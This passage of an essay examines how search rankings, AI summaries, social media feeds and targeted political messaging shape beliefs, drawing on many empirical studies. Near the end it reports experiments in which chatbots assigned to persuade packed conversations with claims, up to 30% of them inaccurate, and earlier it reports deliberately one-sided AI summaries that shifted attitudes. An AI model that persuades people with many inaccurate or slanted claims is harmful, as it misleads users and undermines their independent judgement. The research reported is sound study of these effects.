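Leung and Urminsky also say that the effect requires beliefs that are fairly easy to change. Beliefs about caffeine fit this condition better than beliefs about race, which are often hard to change. Claire at least wants to drop her racist belief, but nobody in these studies was trying to give up something learned in childhood.

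### Does the engine do the narrowing, or the user?

A search engine could also change minds by ranking one side's pages first. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Epstein and Robertson tested this in five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. They reported that rankings favouring one candidate could shift these voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that people showed no awareness of it.

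Epstein has since repeated the experiment on subjects other than elections. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay, and admitted only participants without strong opinions on the subject. The 1,137 participants could use a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes. On the AI question, everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, and only the order differed between groups. One group saw the pages favourable to AI first, another saw the unfavourable ones first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate.

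The headline shifts of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% are increases in the number of people on the favoured side. In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people shown biased rankings chose the favoured side before searching and 155 did afterwards, a 25.0% increase that raised the favoured side's share from 50% to 63%. That is still a lot for a quarter of an hour's reading. The paper appeared in 2024, but Epstein and Li collected the data for the AI and fracking experiments in March 2016, when people knew much less about AI.

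In these two biased groups, 38% of people noticed that something was wrong with the results. In the 2015 work, however, the few people who spotted the bias moved even further towards the favoured candidate than the rest. This suggests that Claire might not be able to discount a feed even once she knew that it was filtering, though people who read more of the results may have been both more likely to notice the slant and more likely to be persuaded.

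Rigged rankings in a laboratory don't tell us how Google ranks. Robertson, who had helped to discover the effect, later joined a team that recorded what Google showed to real people. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, had volunteers install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons. Northeastern University, where some of the team work, gives the numbers as 275 participants in 2018 and 418 in 2020. The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats. The preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), gives the gaps:

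| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked on from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap of 0.037 is about the distance between The Washington Post and The New York Times. Differences in people's search queries, age and other characteristics largely explained even these small gaps in what Google showed them. Unreliable news sites appeared on about 2% of result pages in 2018 and under 1% in 2020. Robertson and colleagues concluded that people encounter partisan and unreliable news more because of their own choices than because of the algorithm. Tech Policy Press quotes their judgement that Google Search contributes little to the use of unreliable news compared with other routes, such as going straight to favourite sites. *Novelty in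 News Search*, a study of the 2020 elections, similarly describes fears about personalised search as overstated and cites evidence that search can widen the range of news people read.

The objection to blaming the algorithm probably defeats the popular version of the "filter bubble", in which Google learns people's politics and hides the other side. It doesn't defeat Leung and Urminsky's version, which needs no personalisation, because two people who type opposite phrases will get different pages even from an engine that gives everyone the same results for the same phrase. Robertson and colleagues did find that query wording went with differences in what people saw. But they measured news sites, and much of what people might read about race, vaccines or eggs is elsewhere.

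The phrase "users' own choices" also overstates how much users choose. People choose their search words, but few deliberately narrow the results, and they click on what the engine has put at the top. Leung and Urminsky found that the results influence beliefs separately from the query. They let 674 people type their own search about a food, then secretly showed them Google's results for either its health benefits or its health risks. Those who saw the benefits rated the food healthier, at 4.30 against 3.62 on the seven-point scale, and both groups found the results equally relevant.

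The choice of engine matters too. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025) reports an audit of Google, Bing, Yandex and Mojeek, in which researchers collected over 1.5 million results on LGBTIQ+ issues in three months. They varied the language, the location and whether the query was neutral or negative. The engine affected exposure to polarising, low-credibility content more than any of these did, but hardly anyone compares engines on exposure to such content when choosing one.

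The useful comparison for Coeckelbergh's argument is between search engine designs. The evidence supports the modest claim that when people are honestly trying to find something out, an engine that takes their slanted queries literally leaves them with a narrower view than one that doesn't.

### What a careful searcher has to do

Someone might search, read only accurate pages and form a true belief. Miller and Record (2013) argue in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* that this belief may still be poorly justified if the searcher doesn't know how the engine chose the pages.

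Miller and Record borrow their account of justification from Hilary Kornblith, who appeared earlier as a sceptic about epistemic agency. In 1983 Kornblith proposed that a belief is justified if the believer has done what a responsible person would do to get at the truth. Miller and Record add that what a responsible person must do depends on what is practicable, and that technology changes what is practicable. Judges at the first modern Olympics picked the winners of sprints by eye. Once photo-finish cameras were available, a judge who called a close race without one was no longer doing the job properly.

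A responsible person who relies on a source should try to find out whether it is biased or incomplete. Users of a search engine can't do this directly, because they don't know how it combines and sorts its sources, how it calculates relevance, which assumptions about the user are built into its results, or which pages are missing from its index. Miller and Record's main example comes from the writer Eli Pariser, who asked two friends to search for "BP" during the company's 2010 oil spill. One got news of the spill and the other got investment information. Neither could have told from her own results that anything was missing. Beliefs that rest mostly on filtered results are therefore less justified than they would be if the user understood the filter or had other sources.

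Users can't inspect a search engine's filter, but they can read a newspaper, watch the evening news or look at sites they didn't reach through the search. Miller and Record think that because these checks are easy, people normally have a duty to make them. In their view, the algorithm's secrecy doesn't excuse someone who fails to check, and not having heard of filtering usually doesn't either. If no check is possible, a responsible person can lower their confidence, believe only that something is so "according to this site", or suspend judgement.

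Earl Conee and Richard Feldman would reject the first step of this argument, because they hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on the evidence the person has. On their view, the person may have a moral or practical duty to collect more evidence, but neglecting it doesn't make the belief unjustified. Miller and Record answer with the example of a scientist who would like boys' higher average scores on a mathematics test to have a biological cause, has some evidence for this, and avoids looking for evidence of a cultural one. He is plainly failing as an inquirer, but Conee and Feldman could agree and still say that his belief fits the evidence he has. The disagreement is similar to the one about Simion and Claire, who reasons well from a poor supply of posts.

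Miller and Record wrote when personalisation looked like the main danger. The data from Robertson and colleagues make it look less serious, at least for news. Secrecy is still a concern, because a ranking that is the same for everyone can be just as secret as a personalised one. But outsiders can test a shared ranking on the public's behalf, as the auditors of the four search engines did. They can't easily do this when every user gets a different page.

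Roof is a harder case for their remedy, because he did compare what he had found with the news. According to Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof's Fateful Google Search*, he asked how the news could be "blowing up the Trayvon Martin case" while ignoring hundreds of murders of white people. He noticed that his two sources disagreed and concluded that the newspapers were hiding something. The Council of Conservative Citizens had encouraged this reading. In 2012 it accused a New Jersey newspaper of censoring the race of alleged attackers, and complained of "blatant media censorship". This is an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, where checking a second source can strengthen the belief, because people take what that source leaves out as proof of a cover-up.

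### When the answer comes before the sources

Heersmink retells an example from Michael Lynch, who wrote about "Google-knowing". Lynch asked Google what had happened to the dinosaurs. The answer in the box at the top of the page was that the Bible gives a framework for explaining them. Creationists had tuned their website so that Google's algorithm would pick it. A person in a hurry would have read only the box. Heersmink recommends reading several sources and rewording the question, for instance as "Why did the dinosaurs go extinct?"

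In 2024 Google began placing summaries written by AI, called AI Overviews, at the top of many result pages. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) from the Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of their visits to such pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% for pages without one, and ended their browsing session after 26% of visits, compared with 16%.

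This evidence is observational, and Google doesn't show overviews at random. They appear more often for long queries and questions, some of which can be answered in a sentence. Chapekis and colleagues found that the differences remained after they controlled for the form of the query and each person's habits, but they don't claim that the overviews caused them. Older kinds of direct answer show the same pattern. According to *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), they leave people more satisfied and less inclined to explore the rest of the page. An experiment described in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) found no significant difference in clicks. Participants clicked on an average of 3.8 results with AI summaries and 4.7 without. But the experiment had only 30 participants, too few to detect a modest effect, and people looking for academic papers have more reason than most searchers to open the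 results.

Even without an AI summary, people opened a result on only 15% of result pages, which may be the more surprising figure. Some searched again or went elsewhere, and others no doubt found what they wanted in the snippets. Google-knowing was already the normal way to use a search engine before AI summaries, which seem to have made it more common.

Opening fewer sources matters more because AI summaries can change people's opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock result pages on four debated health issues. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes towards their stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries that stressed harms had a clear effect on what people intended to do and which policies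 they supported. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top made only a small further difference to attitudes. Summaries that stressed benefits had the most effect on people who knew little about the issue or who trusted AI in general.

A quarter of a standard deviation is a small effect for one page, but people see many pages. The summaries in this experiment were also one-sided by design. A summary that set out the evidence on both sides could show a hurried reader more than the first link, which might be the only one she would otherwise have seen.

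### Broader results, and checking the source

Leung and Urminsky tested this possibility by asking 793 people to put a question to a chatbot about how age affects mental abilities. Half used a version instructed to be relevant and accurate, and half used one instructed to cover several perspectives. Both versions were limited to about 250 words per answer. People who got the broad answer had a more positive view of ageing minds afterwards (3.98 against 3.40) and found the answer just as useful and relevant. The result was similar with a search engine. In one study, 193 people searched about caffeine, and half of them saw Google's results for their own search terms alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". This half ended up with beliefs more favourable to caffeine, again with no loss of relevance. In a survey of 101 people, 84% said they were interested in a "Search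 Broadly" button.

When Leung and Urminsky typed "nuclear energy is good" into Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing, it searched for "nuclear energy pros and cons" instead. But it didn't broaden every query this way, and slanted questions about caffeine still affected people's beliefs.

Remedies that rely on the user did less well. Asking people to search a second time didn't reduce the influence of their original beliefs, though the study had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine how the opposite search might have changed their minds worked better, cutting the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks from 1.67 points to 0.87. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) cites evidence that search tips help people search more effectively, but that people are inconsistent in deciding which results to trust.

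Searching online to check a false news story can make people more likely to believe it, as Kevin Aslett and colleagues found in five experiments published in 2024. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. The researchers suggest that these people were searching in "data voids", topics on which unreliable sites have published and reliable ones haven't. Roof's phrase may have led him to something similar.

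This suggests being careful about what to check, because searching for a claim in its own words tends to bring up the people who make it. Searching for the name of the site can instead show who is behind it and what others think of them. If Roof had looked up the Council of Conservative Citizens, he might have found the Anti-Defamation League's description of it as a white supremacist group, though he might not have cared.

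Broader results may not make beliefs more accurate, and the experiments measured only whether beliefs changed. This hardly matters for caffeine, because there is good evidence of both benefits and risks, but other subjects don't have good evidence on both sides. Leung and Urminsky mention Barack Obama's place of birth, where broadening the results would dilute the misinformation for some users and introduce others to it. If Claire asked whether white people are superior, a page that alternated between geneticists and white supremacists would be broad, but worse than a page of geneticists.

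## Social media feeds and the views they leave out

Claire would at least choose her search terms in a search engine, but on a social media feed a recommender algorithm selects posts for her as soon as she opens the app, without her typing anything.

Such a program typically collects hundreds of candidate posts, some from accounts Claire follows and some from strangers. For each post, it predicts how likely she is to like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. In code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose Claire has a 5% chance of liking a newspaper's report and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, the report scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5, or about 0.05. If she has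 a 3% chance of liking an activist's angry post and a 1% chance of replying, that post scores 0.15 and appears above the report.

This sum doesn't measure whether a post is true or whether Claire agrees with it. The feed narrows only if she responds more to people who share her views. Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble", assumed that users do. Figà Talamanca and Arfini (2022), in *Through the Newsfeed Glass*, retell his example of someone who has Facebook friends on the left and the right but engages mostly with those on the left. The algorithm detects this, and the right-wing friends drop out of the feed. But under X's weights, a post that Claire hates could rank highly if she is likely to argue with it.

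People who worry about filter bubbles often conflate three claims: that feeds reduce exposure to opposing views, that this changes what people believe, and that it makes their beliefs harder to revise. Coeckelbergh's argument depends on the third. Someone who never hears an objection might believe exactly what they would have believed anyway, yet be hard to persuade otherwise. Researchers have often measured exposure and opinions, but they have rarely tested whether feeds make beliefs harder to revise.

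### What people see

The best figures on exposure come from Facebook in 2020. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed what all active adult users in the United States saw in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They used Facebook's estimates of people's politics to sort friends, pages and groups into those that shared a user's leaning, those that clearly leaned the other way, and the rest. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning.

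That is more than three to one, much like the invented feed that kept Claire at 91%. But Nyhan and colleagues classified content by its source rather than its argument, so a conservative uncle's holiday photos count as like-minded content for his conservative niece. For the median user, political posts made up only 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%. Few people saw content almost entirely from like-minded sources. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from such sources, and slightly more than a fifth got less than a quarter from them.

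People befriend others like themselves, so these figures don't show how much of the imbalance came from the algorithm. In an experiment from the same period, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. On Facebook, the change showed them more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the usual algorithm had apparently been showing them less of both. But users on both platforms also saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

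X doesn't fit Pariser's account very well. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that volunteers would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological one, which contains only posts from accounts they follow. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one, so the algorithm showed them a larger share of conservative posts than the accounts they had chosen to follow did. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose slightly, from 52.4% to 54.2%.

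X's algorithm did reduce the share of posts from news organisations, from about 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from about 22% to 27%. The voices missing from a bubble needn't belong to the opposing party. A feed with twice as many posts from activists as from news organisations might count as a bubble even if the activists disagreed with one another.

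Most of the research supports critics of the filter bubble hypothesis. Figà Talamanca and Arfini reviewed it and found that, with three exceptions, studies had found very little evidence of algorithms secluding people. Most Facebook users in these studies engaged with people who held different opinions, and some online communities sought out opponents to debate. Even in the three exceptions, people encountered opposing views. On Twitter, politically knowledgeable users were more enclosed than casual ones, which suggests that interest in politics partly explains why some people see a narrower range of views.

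Coeckelbergh makes his argument only "in so far as" bubbles exist, and he cites Dubois and Blank, who argue that an echo chamber on one platform matters less now that people interested in politics have so many media to choose from. He also objects that an algorithm, rather than the user, controls what reaches the user, an objection that would apply equally to a perfectly balanced feed. But a newspaper editor also selects what readers see, and Coeckelbergh grants that someone or something always has to select, so the objection needs more explanation of why selection by an algorithm is worse.

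### Changing the feed to see whether opinions change

Nyhan and colleagues also tried to broaden people's feeds. For three months around the 2020 election, they ranked all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower for some of their 23,377 volunteers. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and *affective polarization*, or hostility towards the other party. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about half the shift that a single AI summary produced in Xu and colleagues' experiment on health issues.

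This counts against the view that agreeable posts make people much more extreme. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if people heard the other side, because the posts that replaced agreeable ones came mostly from sources with no clear leaning, and exposure to the other side increased only modestly.

Guess and colleagues found that three months of a chronological feed didn't significantly change people's attitudes or political knowledge, although people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research, but the project agreement prevented it from blocking publication. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 US election, so the people who kept the normal algorithm may have seen less misinformation than usual.

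Experiments on YouTube recommendations had a similar outcome. In a study published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues built a copy of the YouTube interface, filled it with real videos and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. They found no consistent effect on opinions about policy. The viewing sessions were short, and because the researchers set the slant themselves, the results don't show how slanted YouTube's own recommendations are.

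The experiment on X differed from the Facebook ones because it also switched an algorithm on. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 active users in the United States to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, which they assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The researchers could therefore measure what happened when people started using the algorithm and, separately, when they stopped. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had:

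| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It didn't affect which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. Nearly all of the change in opinions was among Republicans and independents.

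An effect of 0.12 is at the limit of what the Facebook study could rule out, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. They also concern different platforms and questions, and views on a current war are probably easier to shift than general ideology.

Pariser's theory doesn't explain the effect on X very well, because the algorithm raised the share of conservative content for everyone, whatever their history. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of the result to the accounts people followed, since those who switched the algorithm on were more likely to start following conservative activists.

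Another experiment on X changed the tone of the feed instead of its political balance. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Flagged posts made up roughly a tenth of what people saw. After three days with the usual feed, a browser extension moved these posts lower for some participants and added extra ones for others over the next week.

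People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in Americans' feelings about the other party. The feeds also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but the researchers found no such effect in the survey afterwards.

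The two shifts are surprisingly similar, given that the extension removed 91% of the hostile posts in one experiment and added only 23% in the other. If the effect depended only on the number of posts, the shift from removing them should have been about four times as large. But both estimates have margins of about two degrees either way, so the similarity may be due to chance.

The study by Piccardi and colleagues is good evidence that the order of posts can affect people, but it measured how warmly they felt towards the other party, not what they believed. It may be more relevant to echo chambers than to bubbles, because someone who feels colder towards the other party may be quicker to dismiss what it says, though the researchers didn't test this.

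### Too short to tell?

These experiments may have been too short to show whether bubbles change opinions. The longest lasted three months, and many people have used feeds for more than a decade. The Facebook study couldn't have detected an opinion shift of 0.03 standard deviations over three months. If a feed caused a shift of that size every three months and the shifts added up, they would reach 0.6 standard deviations after five years, which is large. But they might fade instead, as the changes in mood on X apparently did.

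Experiments on individuals also can't measure effects on a whole society. Giving one person a chronological feed doesn't change what her friends have read, or how journalists and politicians have learned to write posts that spread. People in the control group live in the same society, so any influence that reaches both groups doesn't show up in the comparison. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 study in which people who left Facebook became less polarised. They suggest this was because leaving also cut people off from the accounts they followed, which turning off the algorithm doesn't do.

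This reply allows for large effects but gives little reason to believe in them. A short experiment could equally miss slow benefits, such as getting used to people who disagree.

### Getting out again

In his 2025 paper, Coeckelbergh imagines that Claire looks for other views but has trouble leaving her bubble, at least at first or without help. To test this, researchers could recruit people who want to reconsider a belief, give them different feeds for some months, and then show them all the same good evidence. If bubbles make it harder to revise beliefs, people with narrower feeds should change theirs less. None of the feed experiments used this design.

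The closest evidence is in the second column of the table. If X's algorithm had made its regular users more conservative and the effect were easy to undo, switching the algorithm off should have moved them back. It didn't, and with 3,759 people in this part of the experiment, the estimate was precise enough to rule out a full reversal. People still followed the same accounts, so they still saw much of the same content.

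But these people weren't trying to change their minds, and a belief can persist because nobody has given its holder a reason to drop it. Gauthier and colleagues also didn't follow the same people onto the algorithmic feed and then off it. People who had chosen the chronological feed might differ from the rest, for instance in how much they like to be in control, and so might have responded differently.

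In one sense, the algorithm made beliefs easier to revise, since it changed some people's views on Ukraine within seven weeks. But it probably didn't make people more responsive to good evidence, because it showed them more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations.

Nguyen considers epistemic bubbles relatively easy to shatter, unlike echo chambers, as Pollock reports in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*. This is a problem for Coeckelbergh, who takes his definitions from Nguyen but treats both bubbles and echo chambers as obstacles to revising beliefs. If Claire only lacks information, one good article might be enough for her to revise hers.

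Figà Talamanca and Arfini have the opposite worry, that meeting opposing views online may make people cling harder to their own. They start from the idea that people can't tell from the inside whether they know something or merely believe it, and that having a belief challenged is uncomfortable. In conversation, tone of voice and shared manners make this discomfort easier to bear. Online, people meet strangers' opinions without these cues, often among posts meant for different audiences, and defend what they already think. They conclude that the filter bubble is, in a sense, "already in your head".

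If they are right, opening up Claire's feed to other views could backfire. They argue for this on philosophical grounds and don't test it, and the closest experiments have mixed results. Piccardi and colleagues cite field experiments on feeds, including attempts to show people more from the other party, in which polarisation sometimes fell and sometimes rose. How people encounter other views may matter as much as how often they do. Claire might respond quite differently to a patient geneticist's explanation than to an insult containing the same facts.

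### Bubbles worth having

Some philosophers argue that leaving some voices out can help people know more. Lola Medina Vizuete and Daniel Barbarrusa make this case for patients with rare diseases such as cystic fibrosis, an inherited illness that damages the lungs and digestion. *Response to Comments* (Frost-Arnold 2024) connects their case to the size of the group. Even if nobody is prejudiced against a small group and its members post as much as anyone else, their knowledge makes up a tiny share of what everyone reads. A patient who asks a general audience about a side effect might get hundreds of replies from people who have never taken the drug. In a patients' group, she can compare her experience with that of others who have taken it.

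Frost-Arnold also defends spaces where marginalised people talk mostly among themselves. A Black woman who writes about racism may face strangers who harass her or insist she imagined it, and answering them takes time she could spend learning from others with similar experiences. On this view, debate between groups isn't always good for knowledge. Privileged people often have a lot to learn from it, but marginalised people usually know the dominant view already.

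The philosopher Antonio Gaitán Torres asked how marginalised groups differ from an online community of mothers who oppose vaccines, since both favour insiders and limit contact with outsiders. Frost-Arnold answers that marginalised groups, unlike the vaccine opponents, face constant attacks on their ability to produce and share knowledge and are more likely to be right about many topics.

This distinction is reasonable, but a group can't apply it to itself very reliably. The vaccine opponents may feel just as silenced, and the Council of Conservative Citizens also complained of media censorship. Judging whether a group really faces unfair attacks, and whether it tends to be right, requires evidence from outside the group, which people inside a bubble have trouble getting.

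Sheeks (2022), in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble*, opposes the growing number of philosophers who defend bubbles. They may disagree partly about what counts as a bubble. By Nguyen's definition, a bubble leaves out *relevant* voices. A group of patients with cystic fibrosis that excludes people selling miracle cures loses nothing relevant, so it arguably isn't a bubble. It would become one by excluding lung specialists, and its members would probably know less as a result. The group seems most useful when its members chose it, know what it leaves out and still see their doctors. Claire, by contrast, didn't set out to build her feed and can't see what is missing from it.

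If Claire begins to suspect that her upbringing left her with false beliefs, Frost-Arnold's account suggests that she could "lurk" in communities of marginalised people, reading for a long time without joining in. She needn't believe everything she reads. Frost-Arnold borrows the idea of distrusting one's own distrust from the philosopher Karen Jones. If Claire notices that she tends to doubt Black writers, and that prejudice is the most likely explanation, she should give that doubt less weight and look for more evidence before dismissing what they say. This might help her with both an echo chamber and a bubble, since it addresses whom she trusts as well as whom she hears.

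### The European opt-out

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests and behaviour. To comply, a platform might show posts from followed accounts in date order, while TikTok offers videos that are popular locally and around the world. The law doesn't require companies to make the version without profiling the default.

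Letting users choose their feed does little good if the app keeps resetting their choice. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram easier for Dutch users to reach, and to preserve their choice of feed after they close the app.

The American experiments give some idea of what to expect from such a rule. In 2023, X's users could choose between two feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues found that 76% of their participants used the algorithmic one, which was the default. Those on the chronological feed were somewhat more likely to have been to college (63% versus 56%) and to use X for serious news. Most people will probably stay with whatever feed the company gives them, and those who switch may already be more careful about their reading.

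Turning off the algorithm also seems to change what people see more than what they think. On X, people who did so saw more posts from news organisations, but their opinions stayed the same. On Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues found more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, so a feed without profiling isn't necessarily more accurate.

A chronological feed would help Claire less than it appears to. It doesn't rank posts by her past clicks, but it still shows posts from the accounts she chose to follow when she was a convinced white supremacist. She would also have to change which accounts she follows.

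## Targeted political persuasion, from Cambridge Analytica to chatbots

Direct manipulation is deliberate, unlike a feed, which can narrow what Claire reads without anyone wanting her to stay racist. Coeckelbergh's standard example is Cambridge Analytica's work for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

### What Cambridge Analytica did

Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that they could predict people's personality traits from the public pages they liked on Facebook. People who liked pages about George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, for instance, tended to be conservative and conventional. Cambridge Analytica wanted similar predictions about American voters. In *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), a US Federal Trade Commission ruling, Commissioner Phillips described how the firm got them.

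In the summer of 2014, the firm and a Cambridge psychologist, Aleksandr Kogan, paid Americans a few dollars each to answer survey questions and let an app collect their Facebook data. Half of them refused to share the data at first, so a promise was added to the survey that the app wouldn't download names or other identifying information. The app still collected their Facebook user IDs, as well as the names, birthdates, locations and likes of their friends, who hadn't consented. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app, which gave the firm data on 50 to 65 million friends.

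Kogan trained an algorithm on the users' survey answers and likes, then used it to estimate their friends' personalities from likes alone. He and the firm matched the scores to voter records. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt by the time of the ruling and never answered the charges, so the Commission accepted this account unchallenged.

The ICO (2020), the British data protection regulator, seized the firm's computers and tried to reconstruct its methods. It found mostly standard techniques and free software. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for everyone else, including most of the voters the firm wanted to reach. Some of the firm's staff doubted that the predictions were reliable and worried about their bosses' public statements. The ICO also found no involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond early enquiries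 about data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the EU. It suspected that the Facebook data had played some part in the 2016 American election, but couldn't trace particular data to particular advertisements.

The ICO investigated the use of personal data and didn't try to measure the effect on votes. The political scientist Eitan Hersh discussed that effect before a US Senate committee in 2018. According to Tufts Now, he said nobody had publicly produced evidence that the firm's targeting worked, and that its success was implausible given how hard campaigns find it to persuade anyone.

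Coeckelbergh thinks the Cambridge Analytica case shows that AI can influence political beliefs without fake news, by sorting voters and testing thousands of versions of an advertisement. He adds that AI might come to know a person's political beliefs better than she does. In *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, Coeckelbergh (2025) calls the case an early example of AI used for political manipulation and argues that large language models make such campaigns easier, because they can write a different text for each audience. In his view, people manipulated by such a campaign can't make up their own minds.

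The evidence shows that the firm deceived people to get their data and wanted to influence their votes, but not that anyone's beliefs changed. If Claire had been one of the 50 million friends, the firm would have wronged her by taking her data. But if it had tried and failed to manipulate her, she would have had as much control over her beliefs as before.

### Does it help to know the voter?

Most political advertising seems to change few minds. The Nation's *What Netflix's 'Great Hack' Gets Wrong About Cambridge Analytica* reported a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, in which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that most campaign contact had no discernible effect on which candidates people chose in general elections. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925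 Instagram users. Researchers removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 American election. This had no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. Campaigns had aimed most of the presidential advertisements at their own supporters, often to ask for money.

Failing to detect an effect doesn't rule one out. A summary from the Cato Institute puts the upper limit allowed by the data at 30 net votes for every $1,000 of advertising, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 for television. Spending $1 million would gain 30,000 net votes at that limit, though the limit is not the most likely figure.

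Research on how much tailoring adds to persuasion began before chatbots. In a 2023 study described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, Ben Tappin and colleagues showed over 23,000 people various video advertisements about immigration reform or a universal basic income, then used the results to choose advertisements for 5,000 more people. Matching the advertisement to one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Matching on more characteristics gave no further benefit, and the advantage of targeting differed considerably between the two policies. Parties were targeting voters by party long before Facebook, so the result supports that older practice more than the one that made Cambridge Analytica famous.

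Early work with language models gave mixed results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to a person's characteristics were no more persuasive than its best untailored message. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a small advantage for advertisements that matched a reader's personality. They estimated that better matching would lead an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 readers to rate an advertisement as persuasive, though a reader can do so without changing her opinion.

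The best estimate of the effect of personalisation comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science. They gave chatbots people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. An average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 percentage points. Personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of that, 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, similarly found no clear gain from customised messages. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Still, knowing Claire better than she knows herself would apparently give a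 machine little advantage in arguing with her about politics.

### More facts, and more false ones

Chatbots are persuasive because they can produce many claims very quickly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They told each model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group.

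Talking to the models was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by a model. Giving facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than this basic instruction. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

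Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims accurate across all conversations. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive shifted opinions by 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

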